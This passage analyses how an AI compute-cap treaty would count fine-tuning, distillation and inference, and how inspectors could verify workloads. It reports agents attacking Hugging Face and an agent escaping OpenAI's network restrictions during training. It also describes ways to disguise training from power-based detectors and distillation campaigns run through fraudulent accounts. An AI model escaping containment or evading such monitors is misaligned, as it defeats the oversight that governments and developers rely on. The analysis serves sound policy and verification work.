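They derived the figure from a 2022 study of language models known as Chinchilla, which measured how a model's prediction errors fall as its training grows. In their version of its results, the error falls in proportion to computation raised to the power of −0.15. Random variation in the error was about 1 percent, so they looked for a drop of 2 percent to be 95 percent sure that a model had improved. The increase in computation this requires is:

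0.98^(−1 ÷ 0.15) = 1.144

That is 14.4 percent more, which they rounded up to 15. By the same formula, each run in the example would lower the error by about 1.6 percent, too little to detect with that confidence, but the three together would lower it by 4.3 percent. This is a good reason to add runs together, since a rule applied to each run separately would miss a measurable improvement.

It is a weaker argument for 15 percent, because the threshold marks the smallest change a researcher could reliably detect, and a detectable change may not be dangerous. The formula also describes the effect of more general training, while post-training usually concentrates on particular skills.

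The rule would also loosen a cap slightly. A model trained right up to 10^24 FLOP could receive almost 15 percent more compute without any of the extra counting toward the cap. That is small compared with what an unlimited number of separate runs could add.

| Rule | Are the runs added together? | Result for the example |
|---|---|---|
| Draft by Scher and colleagues | No clause in the articles on definitions and training | All runs allowed if inspectors approve |
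| European Commission, original developer | Yes | Same model, below the systemic-risk line |
| European Commission, another company | Unsettled | Just over one-third if added; over on the first run if the original figure is unknown |
| SB 1047 | No | Not covered, even at 100 times the size |
| SB 53 | Yes, for a single developer | Not covered; at 100 times the size, covered on the third run |
| Pistillo and Villalobos | Yes | Post-training counts from the second run; the third would break a cap of 10^24 |

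### The growth of reinforcement learning

The evidence behind the 15 percent proposal comes from a period when post-training used little compute. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a 2023 estimate that fine-tuning typically took less than 1 percent of the compute used in pre-training, and sometimes less than 0.01 percent. At those percentages, hardly any developer would have reached 15 percent, let alone a third.

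Developers have since put much more computation into reinforcement learning, especially for models that work through a problem step by step before answering. DeepSeek built one such model, R1, from the same pre-trained parameters as V3. Scher and colleagues give totals of 3 × 10^24 FLOP for V3 and about 4 × 10^24 for R1. The difference of 10^24 would be a third of V3's total and ten times the draft's limit on post-training.

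However, both totals are rounded to a single digit. The real difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to 2 × 10^24 FLOP, which would be 80 percent of V3's total. Nobody could tell from these figures whether R1 passed the one-third test, or even the 15 percent one. Many other models have no public totals.

It is also unclear how much of a reinforcement learning run should count. The model's attempts at a task are inference, and its parameters change only afterwards. For models without systemic risk, the European Commission counts only computation "directly contributing to parameter updates", which might leave out the attempts. For models with systemic risk, it counts the generation of private training data, even data the developer discards. In both cases, developers can leave out the training of a separate model that scores the attempts.

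If producing attempts took two-thirds of each run in the example, the three runs would total 11 percent of the original training under the narrow count, instead of 34 percent. The MIRI draft would probably count everything, because it covers the whole "computational process" that optimises the parameters.

Capability gained per FLOP varies even more than the accounting does. Pistillo and Villalobos describe a method, UL2R, that drastically improved language models on some tasks with 0.1 to 1 percent of their pre-training computation. By the Chinchilla formula, 1 percent more general training would lower the error by only 0.15 percent. They treat such cases as exceptions to a general rule that small amounts of fine-tuning do not create new abilities. Most of the research they cite for that rule dates from 2023 or earlier, so it provides little evidence about the large reinforcement learning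 runs that followed.

### How far the SS-25 comparison holds

Rules that use a percentage of the original training share the weakness of the case against the SS-25, which depended on an old measurement. The Commission's usual formula for estimating a language model's training computation is:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Tokens are the short pieces of text a model learns from. If the example model has 10 billion parameters, it would have trained on about 13.3 trillion tokens. An outsider can count the parameters of a published model but has to guess the amount of data, much as analysts could measure the Backfire but had to guess its fuel. The three later runs would be 50 percent of the original training if the outsider guessed 9 trillion tokens, and 25 percent if the guess were 18 trillion.

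A government that monitored training from the start would have records of a model's history. Under the MIRI draft, developers must hand over their code, their data and an estimate of the total computation before a large run begins, and inspectors can obtain saved copies of the model during training. These records would exist before any dispute arose. Models trained before the agreement would lack them, but the draft's limit on post-training is a fixed number, so inspectors could apply it without knowing a model's history. They would need that history only to add runs together, which would require establishing which earlier model each run had started from.

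Measurement errors also matter less here than in the missile case. The 5 percent test compared two large weights, and modest errors in either could hide the difference between them. Here the developer measures the additional training directly. The European Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30 percent. If the estimates for the original training and the modification were each off by up to that much, a modification reported as 15 percent of the original training could really be anywhere from 8 to 28 percent. That range is wide, but it still separates a minor adjustment from a second round of training as large as the first.

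The comparison fails for small increases. Adding 1 percent more throw-weight leaves a missile practically unchanged, but UL2R shows that 1 percent more training can make a model much better at some tasks. In the example, 1 percent is 8 × 10^21 FLOP, too little to require monitoring under the MIRI draft.

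## Distillation and synthetic data under a compute cap

Fine-tuning adds computation to an existing model. Distillation passes ability from a teacher model to a student model, so much of the computation behind the student's skills may have been used to train the teacher.

Suppose a developer trains a student model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP, half of the MIRI draft's cap of 10^24. The training data include a trillion tokens generated by a teacher model whose training took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, thirty times the cap. Whether the student is under the cap depends on how much of the teacher's compute counts toward the student's total.

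### How a student learns from a teacher

In ordinary pre-training, a model learns mostly from text that people wrote for other purposes. Much of it is repetitive or wrong, and writers often leave out the steps behind an answer. A teacher model can produce better material, such as problems with full solutions. A developer who controls both models can also train the student on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which carry more information than the chosen token alone.

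The teacher's developer has already paid to find out which patterns lead to good answers, and the student starts from the results. Pistillo and Villalobos use the term "adjusted compute" for the amount a model would have needed to reach the same performance from scratch. They collected several measurements of the saving:

- In one set of experiments, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 percent less computation, a saving of 2.5 times.
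- Orca, a student of GPT-4 and ChatGPT, used about a tenth of ChatGPT's computation.
- MiniMA, a student of a small Llama 2 model, used a fiftieth of its teacher's.
- In reinforcement learning, a student with expert teachers matched a model trained from scratch in 9.58 times fewer steps, and went on to beat its final performance by 42 percent.

The first figure compares models that perform equally well, but the figures for Orca and MiniMA compare a student's computation with its teacher's, which does not by itself show how much ability the student lost. Pistillo and Villalobos concluded that the saving is at most about tenfold. Their evidence dates from 2024 or earlier, so it comes from weaker teachers than those available in 2026.

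### Four ways to count

The teacher in the example has 100 billion active parameters (those it uses for each token). Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, or 2 × 10^11 FLOP, so generating a trillion tokens takes 2 × 10^23 FLOP.

| What counts | Total for the student | Compared with a cap of 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| The student's training | 5 × 10^23 | Half |
| The student's training and the generation of its data | 7 × 10^23 | 70 percent |
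| Both of these and the teacher's training | 3.07 × 10^25 | About 31 times the cap |
| The student's training, multiplied by ten | 5 × 10^24 | Five times the cap |

Counting only the student's training is the easiest rule to check, because inspectors need to watch just one run. But it lets the developer use any amount of compute to produce the data. The developer could use 10^25 FLOP to generate and grade answers with a teacher model, then train the student on the best trillion tokens, and the count would still be 5 × 10^23 FLOP.

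Counting the compute used to generate the data closes that gap, but discarded data then matter too. The student in the example reaches the cap once the teacher has generated 2.5 trillion tokens, so a developer who kept one trillion and discarded more than 60 percent of the output would exceed it. This rule also measures the teacher's size, not its quality. An equally good teacher with a tenth of the active parameters would add only 2 × 10^22.

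If the teacher's training compute is added to the student's, every student of a teacher above the cap is also above it, even if it learned from only a few thousand of the teacher's answers. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest a similar rule, which would cover any student whose teacher exceeds the threshold. The rules differ when the teacher is below the cap. A teacher trained with 8 × 10^23 FLOP and a student trained with 5 × 10^23 are each under the cap, but their total of 1.3 × 10^24 is over it, so only the first rule would cover the student.

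Either rule would be hard to enforce for existing teachers with public parameters, because anyone with enough chips can use them in private. How much this matters depends on the purpose of the cap. If the treaty is meant to halt progress, a student that surpasses its teacher, as in the reinforcement learning experiment, is a bigger problem than one that only approaches its teacher's ability. The latter does not advance the frontier, though it means that ability takes less compute to run.

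The multiplier comes from a second proposal by Pistillo and Villalobos, which would lower the threshold tenfold for distilled models. Its exact value doesn't matter in the example, because any multiplier above two puts the student over the cap. It would matter for a student trained with 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which would be well under the cap with a multiplier of 2.5 but over it with a multiplier of ten.

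A multiplier also needs a rule for students trained only partly on a teacher's output. If the example student has 10 billion parameters, it trained on about 8.3 trillion tokens, and the teacher generated 12 percent of them. Multiplying only that share of the training compute by ten brings the total to 1.04 × 10^24 FLOP, just over the cap.

The MIRI draft defines a training run as a process that optimises a model's parameters. Generating a dataset in advance does not optimise parameters, so on the most natural reading only the 5 × 10^23 FLOP used to train the student would count. Inspectors would still have to approve the run, and could refuse if distillation was not on the list of permitted techniques. If the developer distilled into an existing model, the post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply, and the run would be five times the limit.

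### Synthetic data in the European guidelines

The European Commission chose something close to the second rule when it explained how to test a model against the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Developers must count the compute used to generate private synthetic data (training data made by a model), including discarded samples. They don't have to count the compute used to generate publicly accessible data or to train a "parent" model used in distillation.

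The example student would therefore count as 7 × 10^23 FLOP, far below the threshold. If its teacher's training counted, the student would be three times over it. The two proposals by Pistillo and Villalobos would also give different results. One would cover the student because its teacher is above 10^25 FLOP. The other would multiply the student's own computation by ten, which gives only 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and so would not cover it.

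The Commission left out public synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it from other public text. This exclusion is sensible for text collected from the web, but it gives developers a way to reduce their count. A model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP on private synthetic data that took 2 × 10^24 FLOP to generate has a count of 1.1 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. If the developer publishes the data, the count may fall to 9 × 10^24.

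The line between discarded samples and failed experiments is also unclear. Discarded samples count, but failed experiments in generating synthetic data do not if the developer throws away the results. A developer who generates ten batches and uses one could describe the other nine as rejected samples or as failed experiments. The Commission's general rule is to count whatever contributed to the model's capabilities, which helps only if someone can establish what the discarded batches contributed.

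### Whether anyone can trace the computation

*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, asked the Commission to drop the requirement to track synthetic data. It argued that developers rarely use a whole synthetic dataset in the final training mixture, and that isolating the computation used to generate the portions they do use is "technically infeasible". The Commission kept the requirement for private data.

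The objection is weak when one company runs both models. Discarded data also count, so the company does not have to work out how much compute each sample took. It can record how many tokens the teacher generated for the project and multiply by the compute per token. The Commission's 30 percent margin of error also helps. If the developer in the example knew the student's training compute exactly, the compute used to generate the data could be twice the estimate of 2 × 10^23 and the total would still be within that margin.

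The objection is much stronger for data from another company's model. The buyer can count tokens, but it needs the teacher's active parameter count to convert tokens into FLOP, and many developers keep that count secret. The teacher's owner knows the count but may not know which answers the buyer used for training.

### New York's distillation clause

New York briefly adopted a rule under which a distilled model's status depended on its teacher. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, in December 2025. The signed text defined a "frontier model" as either a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost above $100 million, or a model distilled from one of those, if the student's own computation cost more than $5 million.

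Pistillo and Villalobos use a price of about $100 million for 10^26 FLOP, at which $5 million buys 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The clause therefore set a threshold for student models about twenty times lower than the one for other models, which is stricter than Pistillo and Villalobos's tenfold reduction.

The example is too small for this law, but multiplying every figure by 100 shows how the clause worked. The teacher then takes 3 × 10^27 FLOP, and the student takes 5 × 10^25 at a cost of about $50 million. The student would have been a frontier model despite using only half the compute set by the main threshold. However, the law's duties applied only to developers who had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models, so a company that had trained only this student would have had no duties under the law.

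The definition of distillation left further gaps:

- The student had to be smaller than the teacher and have "similar or equivalent capabilities", so a student of equal size fell outside, as did one that copied only a single dangerous skill.
- The technique had to be supervised learning, in which a model learns from given answers. A teacher that graded a student's attempts during reinforcement learning might not have counted.
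- The teacher had to meet the first definition, so a student of a student was exempt.
- The cost covered only the final training run, which left out the generation of the data.

Hochul had signed the act on condition that lawmakers would amend it, and on 27 March 2026 she signed a version without the distillation clause, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The new definition, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), follows California's SB 53 almost word for word and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The enlarged student would no longer be covered, even if regulators counted the 2 × 10^25 FLOP spent on its data.

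### The accusations of 2026

While New York was removing its clause, American developers were accusing Chinese ones of distilling their models without permission. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reported that OpenAI, in a letter to a House committee on 12 February 2026, described efforts by the Chinese developer DeepSeek to "free-ride" on American work. Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic accepted that distillation is legitimate and that developers routinely use it on their own models. It objected to distillation without permission, but a compute cap would have to count authorised distillation too.

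The largest accusation was against the Chinese company Alibaba. In June, Anthropic wrote to US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had held nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude between April and June (Constantin, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, 2026). On 10 September, it put the number at more than 151 million between May and July (Exame, *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização*, 2026). Either the traffic rose steeply after the period covered in the letter, or Anthropic had attributed more of it to Alibaba. Outsiders can't tell which, because only Anthropic holds the full records.

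Alibaba's operators allegedly made Claude write out its reasoning before answering by adding a fixed instruction to each request. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports that Alibaba then used records of these exchanges to fine-tune three versions of its Qwen models. If each exchange averaged about 6,600 tokens, 151 million exchanges would supply the trillion tokens in the example. That length is plausible for step-by-step reasoning, so the amount of data in the example is realistic.

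The NSA, CISA and FBI made a related argument about cost in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named six Chinese companies and called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of data obtained by distillation. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in early 2025, before GPT-5's release that August. They may have meant later versions of V3.

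The Chinese government rejected the accusations and threatened "countermeasures" if the United States used them to contain Chinese development, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Critics also pointed out that American developers had trained on other people's work without permission. The American company Thinking Machines has also reportedly distilled a Chinese model, using outputs from a Moonshot model as early training data.

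These disputes provide better evidence of how much data was transferred than of how much the student models gained from it. A count of exchanges is not enough to estimate a multiplier, which would require a controlled comparison with the same student trained without the teacher's answers.

They also show how hard it would be to trace teacher models. Tom's Hardware reports that foreign developers have bought logs of other people's conversations with American models, held through legitimate accounts. The teacher model produced that text to answer a customer, and the text became training data only when someone bought it. The buyer may not know which model produced each answer, and the teacher model's owner may never learn of the sale.

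### The comparison with payload and range

The missile export rules address a similar gap between declared figures and real capability by requiring governments to consider the trade-off between payload and range. A distillation multiplier would likewise replace the student model's declared computation with an estimate of its capability.

The missile estimate is far more reliable because it rests on known physics and a few measurable quantities. In the simple rocket model, cutting the payload by three-quarters slightly more than doubled the range. The savings that Pistillo and Villalobos collected range from 2.5 to 50 times, and no accepted equation predicts the saving for a new student. The saving also depends on the teacher, so a multiplier based on 2023 teachers could be wrong for 2026 teachers. And a student may acquire its teacher's skill at mathematics but little of its other knowledge,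 so no single multiplier would fit all its abilities.

Evaluators can test a student model directly after training, much as a state can test-fly a missile. The results would help a regulator decide whether to allow the model's release, but under a compute cap, the regulator has to classify the training run before it begins.

Governments could still adopt a tenfold multiplier as a convention. START I counted many American bombers as ten warheads each, though they could carry up to twenty missiles, and the rule worked despite being inaccurate. But both sides knew the maximum load when they agreed to the lower count. Governments that agreed on a multiplier for distillation would not know how far it might understate the best student models.

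## Inference under a compute cap

A teacher model that writes training data is doing inference, and so is a chatbot that answers a customer. Both use the same chips as training and much the same arithmetic, so an inspector can't tell from a count of FLOP which of these activities took place.

A model with 10^11 active parameters uses about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token. Processing 5 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10^24 FLOP, the MIRI draft's limit for a training run, but changes none of the model's parameters. A chatbot with ten million users would reach that total in 50 days if the model processed 10,000 tokens per user each day. By the European Commission's formula, the same amount of computation could train a new model of that size on about 1.7 trillion tokens.

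The draft therefore limits only processes that optimise parameters. Its definition of the methods used to create frontier models expressly excludes those that don't change a trained model, such as prompting. The chatbot could run indefinitely, which fits Scher and colleagues' aim of letting people keep access to existing models.

Existing threshold rules also leave out inference, mostly by not mentioning it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the EU AI Act, the revoked American executive order and a British code without legal force, and found that none of them mentions inference. That slightly overstates the European position, because the Commission counts inference that generates private training data, though not inference that serves a finished model's users. California's SB 53, which the comparison omits, likewise counts training and later modifications.

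### How far inference can replace training

A developer can get better answers from a model by letting it reason for longer, or by asking it the same question many times and keeping the best answer. Pistillo and Villalobos estimated that using 100 to 1,000 times more computation per request gave about the same performance as 100 times more training. Performance usually levelled off after that, except in mathematics and programming, where 100,000 to a million times more computation per request matched 1,000 to 10,000 times more training. Software can often check answers in those subjects, which makes it easy to pick out a correct one.

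By the first ratio, a model trained with 5 × 10^23 FLOP, half the MIRI cap, could perform like one trained with 5 × 10^25. By the second, a model trained with 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP, a run too small to be monitored under the draft, could match the mathematics and programming performance of one trained at the cap.

These ratios are based on studies from 2022 to 2024, before models trained to reason at length became common. Such models already use a lot of inference by default, so the gain from adding more could be smaller than the ratios imply, or larger if the models make better use of it. In September 2026 Ansari still illustrated the problem with a hundredfold reduction in training compute, in which a model trained with 10^24 FLOP matches one trained with 10^26.

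Substituting inference compute for training compute saves less in total when a model serves many users. Suppose a developer trains with 10^24 FLOP instead of 10^26, then spends 1,000 times the normal 2 × 10^14 FLOP on each 1,000-token answer. Inference would use up the whole saving after about 500 million answers. But a government that wanted good answers to 10,000 hard questions would need only 2 × 10^21 FLOP for inference, a fifth of the level at which the draft requires a report for training. A cap on total inference would therefore restrict a mass-market chatbot long before it restricted the government.

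Pistillo and Villalobos propose a different count. They would convert the extra computation per request into the training it replaces, and add that to the model's total. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP could then count as 10^26. (Their example describes an increase from 10^11 to 10^15 FLOP as three orders of magnitude, when it is four, but the method is clear.)

That might work for a law that imposes reporting duties, but under a cap, a model could become illegal after training because of how someone used it. Its developer couldn't know in advance how many answers users would request, and nobody could count the requests to a model with public parameters. Pistillo and Villalobos also expect enforcement to be difficult for mathematics and programming, because hundreds of existing models are large enough to matter.

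### Four mixed cases

A treaty could classify a workload by whether it changes the model's parameters, by the operator's purpose, or by the capability it produces. All three tests give the same result for an ordinary chatbot, but their results differ for less ordinary uses.

| Workload | Parameter change | Purpose | Resulting capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers generated inside reinforcement learning | Training, if the whole loop is one process | Training | Training, if the model improves |
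| Search and repeated sampling | Inference | Inference | Could count as extra training |
| Updates during use | Training | Inference, if the aim is to serve the user | Depends on the improvement |
| Agents doing AI research | Inference | Development | Counts if the research produces a better model |

**Reinforcement learning.** Suppose a developer spends 10^23 FLOP generating attempts and 5 × 10^22 updating the parameters. The draft would probably count the whole run, which exceeds its post-training limit by 50 percent, although the updates alone use only half the limit. But the developer could generate the attempts in one data centre and do the updates in another. The chips at the first site would receive new copies of the model and send back text, so an inspector who saw only that site might mistake it for a chatbot service. The purpose test gives the right answer as long as the inspector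 knows about both sites.

**Repeated sampling.** The parameter test is easy to apply because an inspector can compare the model before and after sampling, but it misses the whole gain in performance because the parameters don't change. A capability test would measure the gain, but the same model's status would then vary with the number of answers each user requested. If the operator saves the best answers and later trains on them, they become generated training data, and the rules on distillation apply.

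**Updates during use.** An assistant could adjust its parameters after each conversation. At six operations per parameter per token, learning from a 1,000-token conversation would take the example model 6 × 10^14 FLOP. About 170 million such conversations would bring the total to 10^23, the post-training limit. No single update would need a report, and the draft doesn't settle whether the series counts as one run.

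A second assistant might keep written notes and reread them before each conversation. Its parameters would stay fixed, so the draft would count its computation as inference even if it improved as much as the first. Ansari notes that an agent's ability can depend as much on the memory and tools around a model as on the model. The purpose test would treat the two assistants alike, but it would also let a developer describe ordinary training as a service to users.

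**Research agents.** An agent that writes training code is performing inference, while the experiments it starts are training runs, perhaps all below 10^22 FLOP. The harm a cap is meant to prevent would come from the agent's discoveries. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year. An agent that found a year's worth of improvements would make a permitted run of 10^24 FLOP as productive as a run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP with today's algorithms, even if the agent had used very little inference.

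The draft addresses this with separate restrictions on research, which amount to a purpose test. Scher and colleagues accept that these restrictions may not be enough. They think governments would also have to control inference, by "more invasive measures", if a model could substantially automate AI development or cause a catastrophe through inference alone.

Parameter change is the best of the three tests for a hard limit because it doesn't depend on motive and inspectors can check it before anyone measures capability. It needs an explicit rule that attempts made during reinforcement learning count toward the cap, and a separate rule for research agents.

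### What inspectors could learn about a workload

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a scheme in which a data centre's operator keeps a register of the jobs its chips have run. Inspectors rerun parts of some jobs in a data centre that both sides trust, to see whether the results match. The operator then has to show that the unchecked chip-hours are too few for a banned run.

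That last step is demanding. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume for an H100, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 280,000 chip-hours. A data centre with 10,000 H100s supplies 7.3 million chip-hours a month, so inspectors would have to account for more than 96 percent of them to rule out such a run. For a post-training run of 10^23 FLOP, they would have to account for 99.6 percent.

Inspectors could also make large training runs impractical by limiting the connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links among them but a very slow link to everything outside. Users could still get answers over the slow link, because text takes only a few bytes per token. But groups that train one model together must keep exchanging updates to its parameters, and a full set of updates for the example model takes 200 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. The slow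 link would make that exchange inefficient, but it would not stop repeated sampling or research agents, which mainly produce text.

Measuring electricity is less intrusive. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, attached a probe to a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded its power draw ten million times a second. Their 930 five-second recordings covered 17 language models and 25 workloads unrelated to AI. A classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy, including for models absent from its training data. The step that updates the parameters was especially easy to recognise.

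Gargiulo and Kulp then tried four ways of disguising training as inference. A strengthened detector caught at least 99 percent of the training under three of the disguises, without having been trained on the disguise being tested, and did less well on the fourth. These results are good for one chip, but a detector with a 3 percent error rate would misclassify about 300 of 10,000 chips in each reading. Repeated readings would remove many of those errors if they were random, but errors caused by an operator hiding training would not be random.

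*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports worse problems for methods that use only the pattern of power use over time. The study tested three classification rules on five loads that were not training, including inference with requests arriving in regular bursts. Every rule labelled all five as training in at least 97 percent of recordings. Two of the rules also identified asynchronous training, in which the chips don't all update in step, only about half the time. According to the study, a decoy could also carry out the parameter update and discard the result. This might cause a false alarm even with the closer probe that Gargiulo and Kulp used, because that probe looks for the update.

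A false alarm between rival governments is serious because the accused state would have to open its code and data to clear itself. It might refuse for commercial or military reasons, as Russia and the United States refused to disclose missile data. Power readings also do not show what a chip is being used for, since one that generates attempts for reinforcement learning can look like one that answers customers.

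Scher and Thiergart acknowledge most of these limits. They expect classification from power use to be difficult when a well-resourced state tries to evade it, though temporary access to the code would help. They say data centres that both sides trust are "a tall order", and that most of the methods they survey need years of research first. One design, a secure processor that sits beside each AI chip and checks its memory against the declared job, might be ready for existing chips in less than two years.

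Seven of the eight verification proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include on-site inspectors, but only three include rerunning declared jobs. Where checks can't confirm compliance, Koopmanschap and Barten would follow the MIRI draft and have the operator switch the chips off while inspectors check that they stay off. They think this makes control of known facilities technically achievable, but they set aside the legal and commercial drawbacks. These could be large, since switching off a data centre also stops its lawful inference.

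### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI had to draw some of these lines for itself after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company immediately paused inference for its frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed each workload separately before letting it resume.

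OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its "latest models intended for deployment". This purpose test would be hard to apply in a treaty, because two identical runs would have a different status if only one developer planned to release its model. A developer could also change its plans later. OpenAI combined the purpose test with a size test, keeping its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while smaller training runs continued.

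OpenAI also changed its monitoring rules. It had previously concentrated on internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning, and had not monitored all inference and training that used tools. The new rules covered all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. After deciding on 7 August that its next model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities, the company extended monitoring to all of Astra's inference with tools, whether or not the model's parameters changed.

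On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* quotes the company's decision to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. "With tool-use" could apply only to inference, in which case the pause covered all training of those models, or to the whole list, in which case training without tools could continue. IANS took the first reading.

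The phrase "defined broadly" leaves unclear what counts as a tool, and whether a calculator does. OpenAI could settle such questions with an internal message, because it wrote the rule and was the only party bound by it. Two governments with the same sentence in a treaty would have to negotiate an answer. OpenAI was also trying to contain agents that might break into other systems, which made access to tools a sensible boundary. A cap meant to stop models from becoming more capable would need a different boundary, since a model can learn a great deal without using tools.

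### Including inference, exempting it or setting an end date

The Mk-41 dispute was about whether to classify a launcher by what it was equipped to fire or by what it could fire if modified. The same question applies to a data centre, because its operator can switch from inference to training by loading different software. The MIRI draft first places every cluster larger than 16 H100s under monitoring because of its capacity, then classifies each activity by what the chips are doing.

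This is clearer than the INF Treaty's launcher rules, but it leaves inspectors little time. With 10,000 H100s, a developer could complete a banned run of 10^24 FLOP in about 28 hours, so monthly or even weekly inspections could miss it. Slow external links would help by giving inference clusters the kind of physical difference the Romanian launchers lacked, though someone would still have to make sure that nobody added a faster cable.

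Counting all inference from the start would avoid arguments over mixed cases. But it would restrict ordinary services first, as the chatbot example shows, while barely limiting work on a few very hard questions. Safety checks would also use up part of the allowance. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computation as the inference it monitors. Ansari points out that monitoring individual requests intrudes on users' privacy more than monitoring a training run does.

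Verification is a further obstacle. Ansari assessed 20 ways to govern inference and rated none adequate against a highly capable state running its own models, although 15 already have a commercial technical basis. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, and a second rater who checked seven of them agreed exactly on five. Still, a treaty has to bind states, so a general limit on inference would at present be very hard to enforce.

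Exempting inference keeps the rule simple and gives governments more reason to sign. But the exemption becomes more valuable as models make better use of extra computation during inference. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that agreements might later need to focus on inference or post-training.

The SALT II protocol is a discouraging precedent for exempting inference temporarily as a compromise. Its limits on cruise missiles were due to expire just as the American missiles became ready. A compute treaty could reverse the default, so that inference would count toward the cap after three years unless both governments renewed the exemption. But by then companies and public services would depend on the uncounted inference, and both governments would probably renew the exemption regardless of the evidence.

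A trigger based on tests would be harder to dismiss than a date. The draft already provides for evaluations of models trained with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Evaluators could run those models with heavy sampling, and the exemption for heavy sampling could end if the results matched those of a model above the cap. The governments would have to agree on the tests and the amount of sampling before either knew whose models would be affected.

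The draft's thirty-day emergency power is a faster but narrower remedy. It covers the FLOP thresholds and the boundaries of restricted research, which would probably be enough to stop research agents, but not the definition of a training run. Bringing repeated sampling under the cap would therefore take an ordinary amendment, which either the United States or China could veto.
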